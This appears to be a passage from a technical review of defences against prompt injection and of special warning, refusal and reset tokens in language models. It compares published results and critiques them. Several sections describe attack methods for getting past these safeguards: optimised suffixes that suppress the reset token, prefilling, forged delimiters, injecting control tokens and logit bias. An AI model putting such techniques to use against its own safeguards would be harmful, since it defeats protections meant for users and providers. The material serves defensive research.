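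The defence aims to make the model follow the trusted instruction and treat the data only as material to work on. The model should ignore every instruction in the data, including harmless ones, so it doesn't have to judge which are malicious. This simplifies the problem, but it doesn't serve users who want the model to act on a document's contents, such as by completing a to-do list.

### Training the five vectors

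StruQ, an earlier defence by three of the same researchers, fine-tunes the model's weights on examples that contain injections. DefensiveTokens reuse its loss and most of its recipe but leave the weights frozen:

1. Take Cleaned Alpaca, a public collection of about 51,000 instructions, many of which come with data to work on.
2. Have the undefended model answer each one, and keep its answers as the training targets.
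3. Leave half of the examples unchanged. Insert one of two kinds of hand-written injection into the data of the others, without changing their targets.
4. Fill five vectors with random numbers from a standard normal distribution and place them before the input.
5. Go through the examples once, adjusting only the five vectors to make the target answers more likely.

If *t* stands for the vectors, θ for the frozen weights and $f_\theta(x)$ for the undefended model's answer to the clean input *x*, the training problem is

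$$\min_t\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\log p_\theta\big(f_\theta(x)\,\big|\,[t,\tilde x]\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde x$ is *x* itself in half of the examples and *x* with an injection in the other half.

This objective closely resembles the one for robustness tokens, but uses answers instead of image features. The clean half trains the vectors to preserve ordinary behaviour, and the attacked half trains them to restore it. Both methods also have the weakness that their training attacks stay the same as the tokens change.

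The model's own answers make better training targets than the dataset's because they preserve the model's style. Training on the dataset's answers would also fit the vectors to the style of whoever wrote them, which could make the model's answers worse for reasons unrelated to security.

Ordinary prompt tuning trains vectors for one task, such as summarising news. DefensiveTokens have to work with any instruction, so they must change how the model treats the rest of the input rather than store a task. For the Llama models, they consist of 20,480 numbers. Training them took an hour on four A100 graphics cards, similar to fine-tuning.

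### A defence that developers can leave out

The model's weights don't change, so a request without the five vectors gets the same answer the original model would have given. A model provider can publish the vectors as extra special tokens, and each developer can decide when to use them. A developer would include them in an assistant that reads strangers' emails, but could leave them out of a tool that only rewrites the user's own text. The provider can process both kinds of request in the same batch.

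Fine-tuning allows no such choice unless the provider also keeps the original model. LoRA comes closer because its small matrices can stay separate from the model, but Chen and colleagues point out that serving them requires extra infrastructure.

The developer chooses whether to use DefensiveTokens. The attacker controls only the data, so nothing in a web page can remove the embeddings that the developer's software adds to every protected request. Robustness tokens are equally hard to remove, but their inventors claim protection only while the tokens stay secret. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's instruction, the prompt format and the exact embedding values. They have to assume this if providers are to publish the embeddings alongside open models.

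They don't claim any protection against jailbreaks. Someone running an open model at home could simply leave the vectors out.

### Results on four models

Chen and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The SEP benchmark has about 9,100 examples, each with its own injected request. TaskTracker has 31,000, and the injection's position varies between them. InjecAgent has about 1,000 cases in which an agent calls software tools and the injection is meant to make it call a malicious one. For the GCG test, the attacker optimised a string of tokens for each of 208 texts from the AlpacaFarm dataset, using gradients computed with the DefensiveTokens in place. This attack counted as successful if the model's answer began with a word chosen by the attacker.

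The table gives percentages averaged over the four models. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the share of ordinary answers that a GPT-4o judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's. The "sandwich" defence repeats the user's request after the data. SecAlign fine-tunes the model to prefer the answer to the user's request over the answer to the injection.

| Defence | SEP | TaskTracker | InjecAgent | GCG | Answers preferred |
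|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 27.0 | 26.6 | 95.2 | 29.8 |
| Sandwich | 64.3 | 11.0 | 12.8 | 99.8 | 29.9 |
| DefensiveTokens | 4.3 | 0.24 | 5.2 | 48.8 | 29.7 |
| StruQ, LoRA | 4.6 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 38.4 | 29.6 |
| StruQ, all weights | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| SecAlign, LoRA | 14.0 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 37.4 | 28.7 |

Against hand-written injections, the five vectors do about as well as fine-tuning and barely reduce answer quality on this measure. They are weaker than fine-tuning on InjecAgent, mostly because of Qwen, where they reduced attack success only from 23.5% to 15.8%. The sandwich defence, which requires no training, reduced it to 11.7%.

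With DefensiveTokens, GCG succeeds 48.8% of the time on average, down from 95.2%. This is a real improvement, especially since the attacker knew the embeddings. In the equivalent test by Eskandar and colleagues, image tokens trained on fixed attacks kept only 1 to 3% accuracy. The text result is weaker evidence, however, because GCG on text is a far less reliable search than PGD on images, and a better search might well have raised the success rate.

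The average also conceals large differences between models. These are the GCG success rates, in per cent:

| Defence | Llama3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | Falcon3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| DefensiveTokens | 37.5 | 24.6 | 59.4 | 73.6 |
| StruQ, LoRA | 4.8 | 10.1 | 73.1 | 65.4 |
| StruQ, all weights | 2.9 | 17.3 | 48.8 | 46.2 |
| SecAlign, LoRA | 1.9 | 1.0 | 81.7 | 64.9 |

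Every kind of fine-tuning beats the tokens on the two Llama models, usually by a wide margin, but the tokens beat both LoRA versions on Falcon. Chen and colleagues describe the tokens as slightly weaker than fine-tuning under optimised attacks, which understates their weakness on Llama and their strength on Falcon. The choice of backbone affects the results at least as much as the choice of defence.

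### Number, position, starting values and loss

Chen and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time, mostly on Llama3.1-8B and always with hand-written injections into the 208 AlpacaFarm texts. Each text makes up 0.48% of the test, so differences of a percentage point or less mean little.

One vector was enough to bring attack success below 1% on the Llama models, but Falcon needed more. Falcon's attack success rate fell from 84.62% to 70.19% with one vector, 4.81% with five and 0.48% with twenty, though using twenty also lowered its answer score by 2.4 points. On Qwen, attack success was slightly higher with twenty vectors (2.88%) than with five (0.96%).

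Placing the vectors at the end of the input stopped every attack but made the answers much worse. With five vectors at the end, the judge preferred the model's answers only 5.08% of the time, compared with 28.53% for vectors at the start. Tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so the difference can't come from tokens at the start attending to everything after them, as Chen and colleagues suggest. A likelier reason is that vectors at the end come too late to change how the model reads the instruction and the data, so they can affect only the answer.

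Starting the vectors from random numbers worked better than starting them from the embedding of a space character. With one vector, attack success was 0.48% from a random start and 7.7% from a space. Twenty vectors blocked all attacks from either start, but the answer score was 29.00% with random values and 25.88% with spaces. Starting from the words of a security instruction gave an answer score of 25.74%, although starting from real words works best in ordinary prompt tuning.

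SecAlign's loss, which also penalises the answer to the injection, reduced attack success to zero, but with twenty vectors it lowered the answer score from 29.00% to 19.61%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few embeddings are not enough to learn this harder objective.

The learning rate also mattered. With one vector, attacks succeeded 0.48% of the time at a learning rate of 0.1 and 11.06% at 1, but a rate of 0.01 gave no protection (71.63%). Five training runs with the same settings produced attack success rates on SEP between 1.47% and 4.22%, so a gap of one or two points between two defences on that benchmark could be due to chance.

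### Are the vectors special because they are so large?

Chen and colleagues attribute the success of DefensiveTokens to their being continuous vectors, which don't have to match the embeddings of existing tokens. In Llama3.1-8B, the 1-norm (the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries) of the vocabulary embeddings averages 34 and never exceeds 47, while that of the trained DefensiveTokens averages 4,332. Chen and colleagues take this difference as a hint that no combination of existing tokens could do the same job.

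Most of that size, however, was there before training. The absolute value of a standard normal number averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$, so a random vector with 4,096 entries has an expected 1-norm of

$$4096\times\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 3{,}270$$

That norm is already 96 times the vocabulary's average before training, which raised it by only about a third. Five random vectors that gave no protection would be just as likely to have large norms.

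Training changed the vectors considerably. If the changes were independent of the starting values, a typical entry must have moved by about 0.9 to produce the observed norm, so the learned change alone is large compared with a word's embedding. Entries in robustness tokens, which also start with a standard deviation of 1, can move by only about 0.2. The large change in DefensiveTokens may just reflect the high learning rate, and it doesn't prove that the defence needs vectors of this size.

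An added vector's length also has less effect than one might expect. Llama models rescale every vector to a standard length before each attention block, so the first layer responds almost entirely to the vector's direction. Length matters later, because each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and the same addition changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's. DefensiveTokens may therefore keep their starting direction through more layers than word embeddings do. An easy test would be to shrink the trained vectors to the length of ordinary embeddings and see whether they still work, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

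The DefensiveTokens paper's comparison with learned text doesn't settle the matter either. It ran TextGrad for 150 steps, with GPT-4o suggesting improvements to a written prompt. The results were erratic. On Llama3-8B, the prompt blocked every hand-written attack on AlpacaFarm, but on SEP the judge preferred only 1.1% of the model's answers. On Qwen, 97.6% of the AlpacaFarm attacks succeeded. A fairer comparison would use gradients to search for real tokens, as RPO does, with the same loss and data as DefensiveTokens.

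### Tests by other researchers

Penman tested DefensiveTokens on Llama3.1-8B in 2026 as a baseline for a rival defence, semantic overlays. The attacks did not adapt to any of the defences. Meta-SecAlign is a later version of SecAlign. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | No defence | DefensiveTokens | Meta-SecAlign | Semantic overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, TensorTrust | 68.9 | 36.5 | 43.2 | 4.4 |
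| Attack success, PIArena (HotpotQA and NQ) | 59.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success, PIArena (SQuAD) | 95.0 | 17.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Extra questions answered when the user asks them | 91.3 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 89.3 |

TensorTrust consists of attacks people wrote to get past a model guarding an access code. They look quite unlike the injections in the training data, and more than a third still succeed against the tokens. PIArena hides realistic injections in passages the model needs to answer a question, and the tokens block most of these.

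The last row shows a side effect that the original paper missed. Each SEP example pairs a task with an unrelated extra question. A well-defended model ignores the question when it appears in the data but answers it when the user asks. With DefensiveTokens, the model answered the user's own extra question only 55.3% of the time. This is probably because the extra instruction in the attacked training examples was always one to ignore, so training could produce vectors that make the model do only the main task. Chen and colleagues measured general answer quality, which would barely reflect this problem, and they acknowledged that they didn't know the effect on other tests of usefulness. Penman's measurement covers only 300 examples, but a drop of 36 points is too large to attribute to chance.

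The defence carries over to other languages. In *A Cross-Lingual Security Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Small Language Models* (2026), Fuziwara Filho, de Aguiar and Traina trained five tokens on Portuguese medical questions, then translated the test injections into four languages while leaving the instructions and questions in Portuguese. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded without and with the tokens.

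| Language of the injection | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 18.38 → 3.86 | 99.63 → 3.54 | 53.55 → 18.48 |
| Spanish | 4.47 → 0.46 | 44.30 → 0.23 | 61.10 → 25.96 |
| French | 5.68 → 3.34 | 48.18 → 3.36 | 47.25 → 16.31 |
| English | 9.85 → 1.23 | 99.20 → 1.65 | 66.95 → 15.42 |
| German | 1.18 → 0.09 | 47.09 → 0.41 | 44.69 → 18.41 |

So the vectors don't simply react to particular Portuguese phrases, but they may still react to the form of the attack, since all seven kinds of hand-written injection in the test also appeared in training. The protection again depends heavily on the backbone, and Phi-4 Mini remained fairly easy to attack in every language. Fuziwara Filho and colleagues counted successful attacks but did not measure whether the medical answers stayed useful.

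Developers can also combine the tokens with fine-tuning. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes developers who trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences, froze it, and then trained 20 DefensiveTokens to place before its input.

### What the defeat of StruQ implies

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an attack designed to break DefensiveTokens, beyond the GCG test in the original paper. Nasr and colleagues did not include DefensiveTokens among the twelve defences they tested, although two of the researchers behind it, Nicholas Carlini and Chawin Sitawarin, also worked on that study. The closest evidence comes from attacks on StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.

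The reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues beat StruQ in every case they tried, usually by imitating instructions from the system, and their search-based attack did almost as well against Meta-SecAlign. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) instead used the models' weights in an attention-based attack that reached success rates of up to 70% against StruQ and SecAlign.

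Nasr and colleagues blame the training data. Both defences were trained on a fixed set of simple injections, and experience with images suggests that such training fails against attacks outside the set. DefensiveTokens use StruQ's loss and the same kind of data, so they have the same flaw. They also have far fewer trainable parameters to compensate for it and did worse than StruQ on average under GCG, so a strong search would probably defeat them too.

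These results don't establish the attack success rate against the tokens, though. The tokens change the model differently from StruQ, and on Falcon they withstood GCG better than StruQ's LoRA version did. An attack that always succeeds against StruQ could succeed against the tokens 70% of the time, for example, or 100%. The failure of one training set also doesn't show that a few vectors could never provide robustness, and it leaves open how well they would do after training on stronger attacks.

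The low scores on hand-written attacks, including the 0.24% on TaskTracker, are compatible with almost any success rate for a determined attacker. In *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the fixed attacks in InjecAgent never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, even without an added defence. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, using a method called RL-Hammer, succeeded 97% of the time on the same benchmark.

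### Marking where the data begins

DefensiveTokens all sit at the front, so they have to rely on the model's own delimiters to show where the untrusted text starts. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, train the delimiters themselves. Their learnable trust-boundary delimiters are four vectors that mark the beginning and end of the instruction *I* and of the data *D*:

$$[t_{\mathrm{IB}},\,I,\,t_{\mathrm{IE}},\,t_{\mathrm{DB}},\,D,\,t_{\mathrm{DE}}]$$

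The backbone stays frozen. For attacked examples, the loss contains both the undefended model's answer to the clean input, $y^+$, and its answer to the attacked one, $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(y^+)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\log p(y^+)-\log p(y^-)\big)\Big)$$

The left-hand term is the loss that DefensiveTokens use. The other term rewards the model for assigning a higher probability to $y^+$ than to $y^-$. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.3, adding this term did not reduce answer quality on the two Llama models. A few embeddings can therefore learn from preferences, at least as long as the original loss remains dominant, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that they can't was too broad.

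Zhao and colleagues report lower attack success than DefensiveTokens on SEP for all four models. The gap is widest for Falcon (1.57% against 6.70%) and narrowest for Llama3.1-8B (2.00% against 2.81%), where it is smaller than the variation between training runs of DefensiveTokens. They also trained four vectors at the front to test whether position explains the gap. The table compares the results for Llama3.1-8B with the original DefensiveTokens.

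| Vectors | AlpacaFarm attack success (%) | SEP attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four at the front | 23.08 | 33.81 |
| Four at the boundaries, same loss | 0.48 | 3.43 |
| Four at the boundaries, with the preference term | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Five DefensiveTokens at the front | 0.48 | 2.81 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the top two rows that position is critical. But Chen and colleagues reached 0.48% on AlpacaFarm with a single vector at the front of the same model. Something other than position must have made the four front vectors perform so badly, perhaps bad luck in one run or the different mix of training attacks. The boundary vectors have no clear advantage over the original DefensiveTokens on this model until the preference term is added.

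The claim that the new delimiters give better answer quality than fine-tuned models is also doubtful. The paper's scores for StruQ and SecAlign are identical to those Chen and colleagues published in 2025, but its score for the undefended Llama3-8B is 33.82%, up from 26.5% in the earlier paper. The new delimiters were scored on the more generous scale, so comparing them with the old figures overstates their relative quality.

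In one test, which Zhao and colleagues call adaptive, the attacker knows the four delimiters and surrounds the injection with forged ones in five different arrangements. The success rate was at most 0.48% on any model. But the training data included the same five arrangements, and the paper reports no attack that searches for new text by gradient or by trial and error. The result shows that the model can learn to ignore forged delimiters, but the delimiters have been tested less thoroughly than DefensiveTokens.

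### Other small additions to a frozen model

An added token has a built-in limitation here. In a single attention step it takes a share from every other token in proportion, so it can't reduce the attention to an injection without also reducing the attention to the user's request. Shilov and colleagues remove this limitation with learned gates. Each attention head gets a few numbers *g* that depend only on whether the tokens involved are trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format, and the head's attention becomes

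$$\tilde a_{ij}\propto\sigma(g_{c_i c_j})\exp\big(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\big)$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the categories of the two tokens. Suppose a head gives equal attention to a request and an injection. An added token would leave them equal, but a gate of 0.1 on untrusted text cuts the injection's share from 50% to 9%. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the data.

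For GPT-OSS-20B, the gates amount to 18,432 numbers, slightly fewer than in five DefensiveTokens for Llama. The strongest RL-Hammer attacker succeeded against this model 97% of the time with no added defence, 85% after fine-tuning with the SecAlign recipe and 10% with the gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. The gates were also trained on fixed injections, so such training doesn't always fail as badly as it did for StruQ. The 10% may be too low, because the attacker trained directly against the gates succeeded too rarely at first to learn much, and the most successful attacker was one trained against SecAlign. Attackers with access to the weights can still succeed, but they needed roughly three times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate.

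Penman's overlays change the model's internal vectors at the positions of the untrusted text, in every layer but the first. The full version uses small networks with 49 million parameters. On Qwen3.5-9B, a much simpler version that adds one fixed vector per layer came close to the full version, with 13.1% attack success on TensorTrust compared with 6.4%. It also answered the user's extra questions about as often (92.9% compared with 93.1%). Fixed vectors can evidently separate the two kinds of instruction if they act on the untrusted text itself, which vectors at the front of the input can't do directly.

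The overlays were much weaker against an attacker with the weights. GCG broke the full version on 72% of 50 texts. Adversarial training for 300 steps, updating only the overlay, reduced this to 14%. The test is small, but it suggests that adversarial training of a small addition can make a frozen language model much more robust.

Chen, who led the work on DefensiveTokens, also led work with Peng and colleagues that applies adversarial training to the model's weights. During training, they use PAIR to write new injections against the current model and train on the best of 240 attempts. SecAlign's loss keeps the model close to the undefended model's behaviour on the attacked input, which is the behaviour the defence should remove. Their loss instead uses the undefended model's behaviour on the clean input, much as DefensiveTokens use clean answers as targets. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated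 tasks for agents with tools, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded 8.8% of the time against the resulting 27-billion-parameter model and 78.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

No one appears to have trained DefensiveTokens in this way. Chen, Peng and colleagues have published the injections from their training, so a first attempt would not need to generate its own attacks. However, those injections were optimised against a different model, and the tokens would again be trained on a fixed set.

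## Special tokens that a language model writes as a warning or refusal

A developer can also train a language model to write a special token itself, either to warn that an answer is harmful or to mark it as a refusal. At every step, the model calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, so the surrounding software can check the special token's probability or look for the token in the output. The software can then remove the token before the user sees the answer.

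This design requires training the model's weights, because the model has to learn when to write the new token, whereas DefensiveTokens work with a frozen model. Checking for the token afterwards takes almost no compute, while a separate classifier would have to process the whole text again.

### Red flag tokens

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.2, Mistral and Phi-3.5 to write a "red flag" token whenever an answer is harmful or about to become so. For this they used a token that each model's makers had reserved in the vocabulary but never assigned. The training data consisted of harmful requests from HarmBench, with 32 harmful answers to each, and 5,000 ordinary requests.

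For each harmful answer $\hat y$ to a request $\hat x$, the method picks a random position *i*, usually an early one, and inserts the flag there. The loss has three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}={}&-3\sum_{j=k}^{i}\log p_\theta(\mathrm{flag}\mid\hat x,\hat y_{<j})\\&+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\hat y_{\ge i}\mid\hat x,\hat y_{<i},\mathrm{flag})\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\hat y_{\ge i}\mid\hat x,\hat y_{<i})\big)\\&+8\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\end{aligned}$$

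Here $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model. The top line makes the flag more likely at every position from *k* to *i* of a harmful answer. For some of the models, training skips the first 16 tokens (*k* = 16), because a flag right after the request is based on the request alone and becomes more likely in refusals too. The middle line trains the model to continue after the flag as the original model would have continued without it. The bottom line, which has the largest weight, keeps answers to ordinary requests unchanged.

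The model finishes the harmful answer even after writing the flag, so the provider's software has to block the answer. If the service displays answers as the model writes them, the user may already have read the part before the flag. Training a model to write the flag changes very little, whereas conventional safety training has to replace a whole harmful answer with a refusal, which can make the model less useful in other ways. But the flag can't protect a model whose weights the attacker has, as Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge, because the attacker can ignore the flag.

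In the tests, the software blocked an answer once the flag's probability passed 0.001 for Llama and Phi or 0.01 for Mistral, even if the model hadn't written the flag. A model that gave the flag a probability of 0.001 would write it only about once in a thousand such positions, so in practice the flag's probability serves as the score of a built-in classifier.

### Attacks and false alarms

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the flag on 159 harmful requests. In one attack, called prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. In another, the attacker requests up to 16 answers, hoping that one will be harmful. Two stronger attacks require access to the model's weights. One optimises ten input vectors without limiting their size, and the other removes the internal direction associated with refusal. An attack counted as failed if the model refused or if the flag's probability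 passed the threshold.

The paper describes the method as robust to prefilling and to PAIR's rewritten jailbreaks. The method did not defend well against GCG, but it still did considerably better than the original model.

The scoring favours the flag in two ways. First, it gives the defence a second chance to succeed, so adding a flag to an otherwise unchanged model can only raise the score, and the drawback appears only in false alarms. Second, in the prefilling test, the software also checked the words the attacker had supplied. A provider could do this too, but some of the successes may come from detecting the attacker's text rather than the model's.

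The test for false alarms used 159 harmless requests, 40 of them worded much like the harmful ones. This sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. Even if none had triggered the flag, the true rate could be almost 2% (at 95% confidence), or nearly 19,000 wrongly blocked answers per million ordinary requests. Long answers are more likely to be wrongly blocked because the software checks the flag's probability at every token. However, the flag's probability stayed low through ordinary conversations with several exchanges and rose sharply when a harmful answer followed, even though the training data contained only single exchanges.

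### Whether the token survives further training

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which can undo its safety training. Xhonneux and colleagues stored the flag's training in a separate LoRA module. After an attacker had fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples, they added the module back, sometimes more than once. This restored a significant part of the protection, but stronger protection still made the model less useful. Adding the module had little effect on harmless fine-tuning. Training on school mathematics raised Llama's score on the subject from 24.1% to 61.0%, and the score was 62.2% with the module added once and 59.4% with it added twice.

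Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that a model should learn such a token during pre-training. They pre-trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text in which a harmfulness tag appeared throughout unsafe passages. As the model writes, the software compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, attacks on the model succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model that had learned the tag only in fine-tuning.

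However, the two models also had different pre-training data. The 8% model was pre-trained on rewritten versions of harmful web pages, examples of refusals and moral lessons, and this data alone lowered attack success from 38.8% to 20.0%. Learning the tag in pre-training lowered the 20.0% by about 12 percentage points, and learning it in fine-tuning lowered the 38.8% by about 9. Learning the tag early probably helps, but much less than the gap between 8% and 30% suggests.

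### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, had a different aim. Operators disagree about how often a model should refuse, and changing the refusal rate usually means retraining the model with a different mix of examples. Jain and colleagues put a "refuse" token in front of every refusal in the training data and a "respond" token in front of every other answer. The model then learns to begin each answer with one of the two, and to continue accordingly. The operator sets a threshold *T*, and the software inserts the refuse token whenever

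$$p(\mathrm{refuse}\mid x)>T$$

Lowering *T* produces more refusals without retraining. The probability is available before the model writes anything, so an operator can try many thresholds with little compute.

Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and tested it on 1,000 requests that it should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Training with the tokens lowered the share of wrongful refusals from 18.2% to 13.3%, even without a threshold. Setting the threshold *T* to 0.1 increased correct refusals but also raised wrongful ones to 22.8%. A version with a separate refuse token for each of five categories gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for two categories raised correct refusals of unanswerable questions from 85.6% to 93.6%, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

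The token doesn't fully determine whether the model answers. After a refuse token, the model still answered in 29 of 1,048 cases, often with a disclaimer first. After a respond token, it refused in 46 of 323 cases.

Refusal tokens were not designed as a defence against attackers. Jain and colleagues state that they assume users aren't malicious, and many of the requests to be refused are harmless, such as questions with a false premise or about events after the model's training. The model chooses its token at the start of the answer, so an attacker who can prefill the opening words can skip that choice, though a red flag token can still appear later in the answer.

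### Optimising against the token

An attacker can search for a jailbreak that produces a harmful answer and also keeps the warning token's probability low. In their gradient attacks, Xhonneux and colleagues sought only the harmful answer, by making an agreeable opening more likely. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an attack that does both.

The best available test is of a related token. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to write a "reset" token when they had begun a harmful answer, then start again with a safe one. The software deletes everything up to the token. On ordinary lists of harmful requests, the method lowered Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5%. The model reset about half of its answers to those requests, although far fewer would have been unsafe, but it almost never reset in ordinary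 conversation.

Their adaptive attack uses GCG to find a string *a* that, added to request *x*, minimises

$$-\log p(t\mid x,a)+\sum_i\max\big(0,\;5+\log p(\mathrm{reset}\mid x,a,t_{<i})\big)$$

where *t* is the harmful answer the attacker wants. The sum penalises any position where the reset token's probability exceeds $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. If the model writes *t* but resets later, the attack extends *t* to include the additional text and continues the search. It ran for up to an hour per request on an H100 graphics card, about four times the usual computation for GCG.

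The table shows attack success without and with the reset token, and how often the trained model reset its answer. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Gemma 2 2B: success | Gemma: resets | Llama 3 8B: success | Llama: resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4 → 11.6 | 92.7 | 85.0 → 2.6 | 98.9 |
| AutoDAN | 82.0 → 60.0 | 23.5 | 84.0 → 37.0 | 84.5 |
| GCG | 77.0 → 32.0 | 53.0 | 62.5 → 16.5 | 69.0 |
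| Adaptive GCG | 82.0 → 27.5 | 34.5 | 73.0 → 21.0 | 36.5 |

The adaptive attack suppressed the token, cutting Llama's reset rate from 69.0% to 36.5%. But it succeeded only slightly more often than ordinary GCG on Llama, and less often on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that the defence is hard to defeat by optimisation. It is equally plausible that the search was too weak, as early tests of RPO were, because AutoDAN succeeded more often than the adaptive attack on both models while ignoring the reset token.

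Under AutoDAN attacks, Llama reset 84.5% of its answers, yet 37.0% of the attacks succeeded, so in at least 21.5% of cases the new answer was harmful too. The software could easily fix this by replacing everything after a reset with a fixed refusal, an option that Zhang and colleagues mention. AutoDAN could then succeed at most 15.5% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) extends the idea with a model that signals how many tokens to delete. It reports much lower attack success rates for GCG, harmful text inserted partway through an answer, and changes to the sampling settings. These tests are broader, but none specifically tries to suppress the signal.

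The same kind of attack would apply to red flags if a company used a flagged version of a model whose weights it had also published. The attacker would have to keep the flag's probability below 0.1% at every position, a stricter limit than the 0.7% for the reset token. An attacker without the weights could still use the service's blocking decisions as feedback, much as RayS uses an image classifier's decisions.

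### Keeping control tokens out of user input

A user who can enter the respond token at the end of a request, or at the start of the answer, takes over the operator's control. Jain and colleagues raise this attack and write that, in an API setting, "the user should not have access to such a token". In one of their tests, switching off the refuse token cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests from 90.5% to 63.5% without any jailbreak, which indicates what such an attack could do.

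Entering a red flag token could be equally useful to an attacker. The loss trains the model to behave like the original model after the flag, and the original was not trained to write one. A user who placed the flag at the start of an answer might therefore stop the model from writing it again. Xhonneux and colleagues assume that the provider filters out the token and hides its probability from users.

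The usual remedy is to process user text so that it can never produce a control token. If someone types the token's name, the tokenizer should split it into ordinary text tokens. The same rule must cover prefilled answers and retrieved documents. Providers also need to restrict logit bias, a setting in some services that raises or lowers the probability of chosen tokens. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can't use it on the reset token. This restriction matters because a strong negative bias on that token doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

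Filtering isn't completely reliable either. *MetaBreak* (2025), a study of jailbreaks that misuse special tokens in online services, describes ways to evade these filters and recommends combining filtering with other safeguards. No one can enforce filtering when people run a model on their own computers, because they control the tokenizer as well as the weights.
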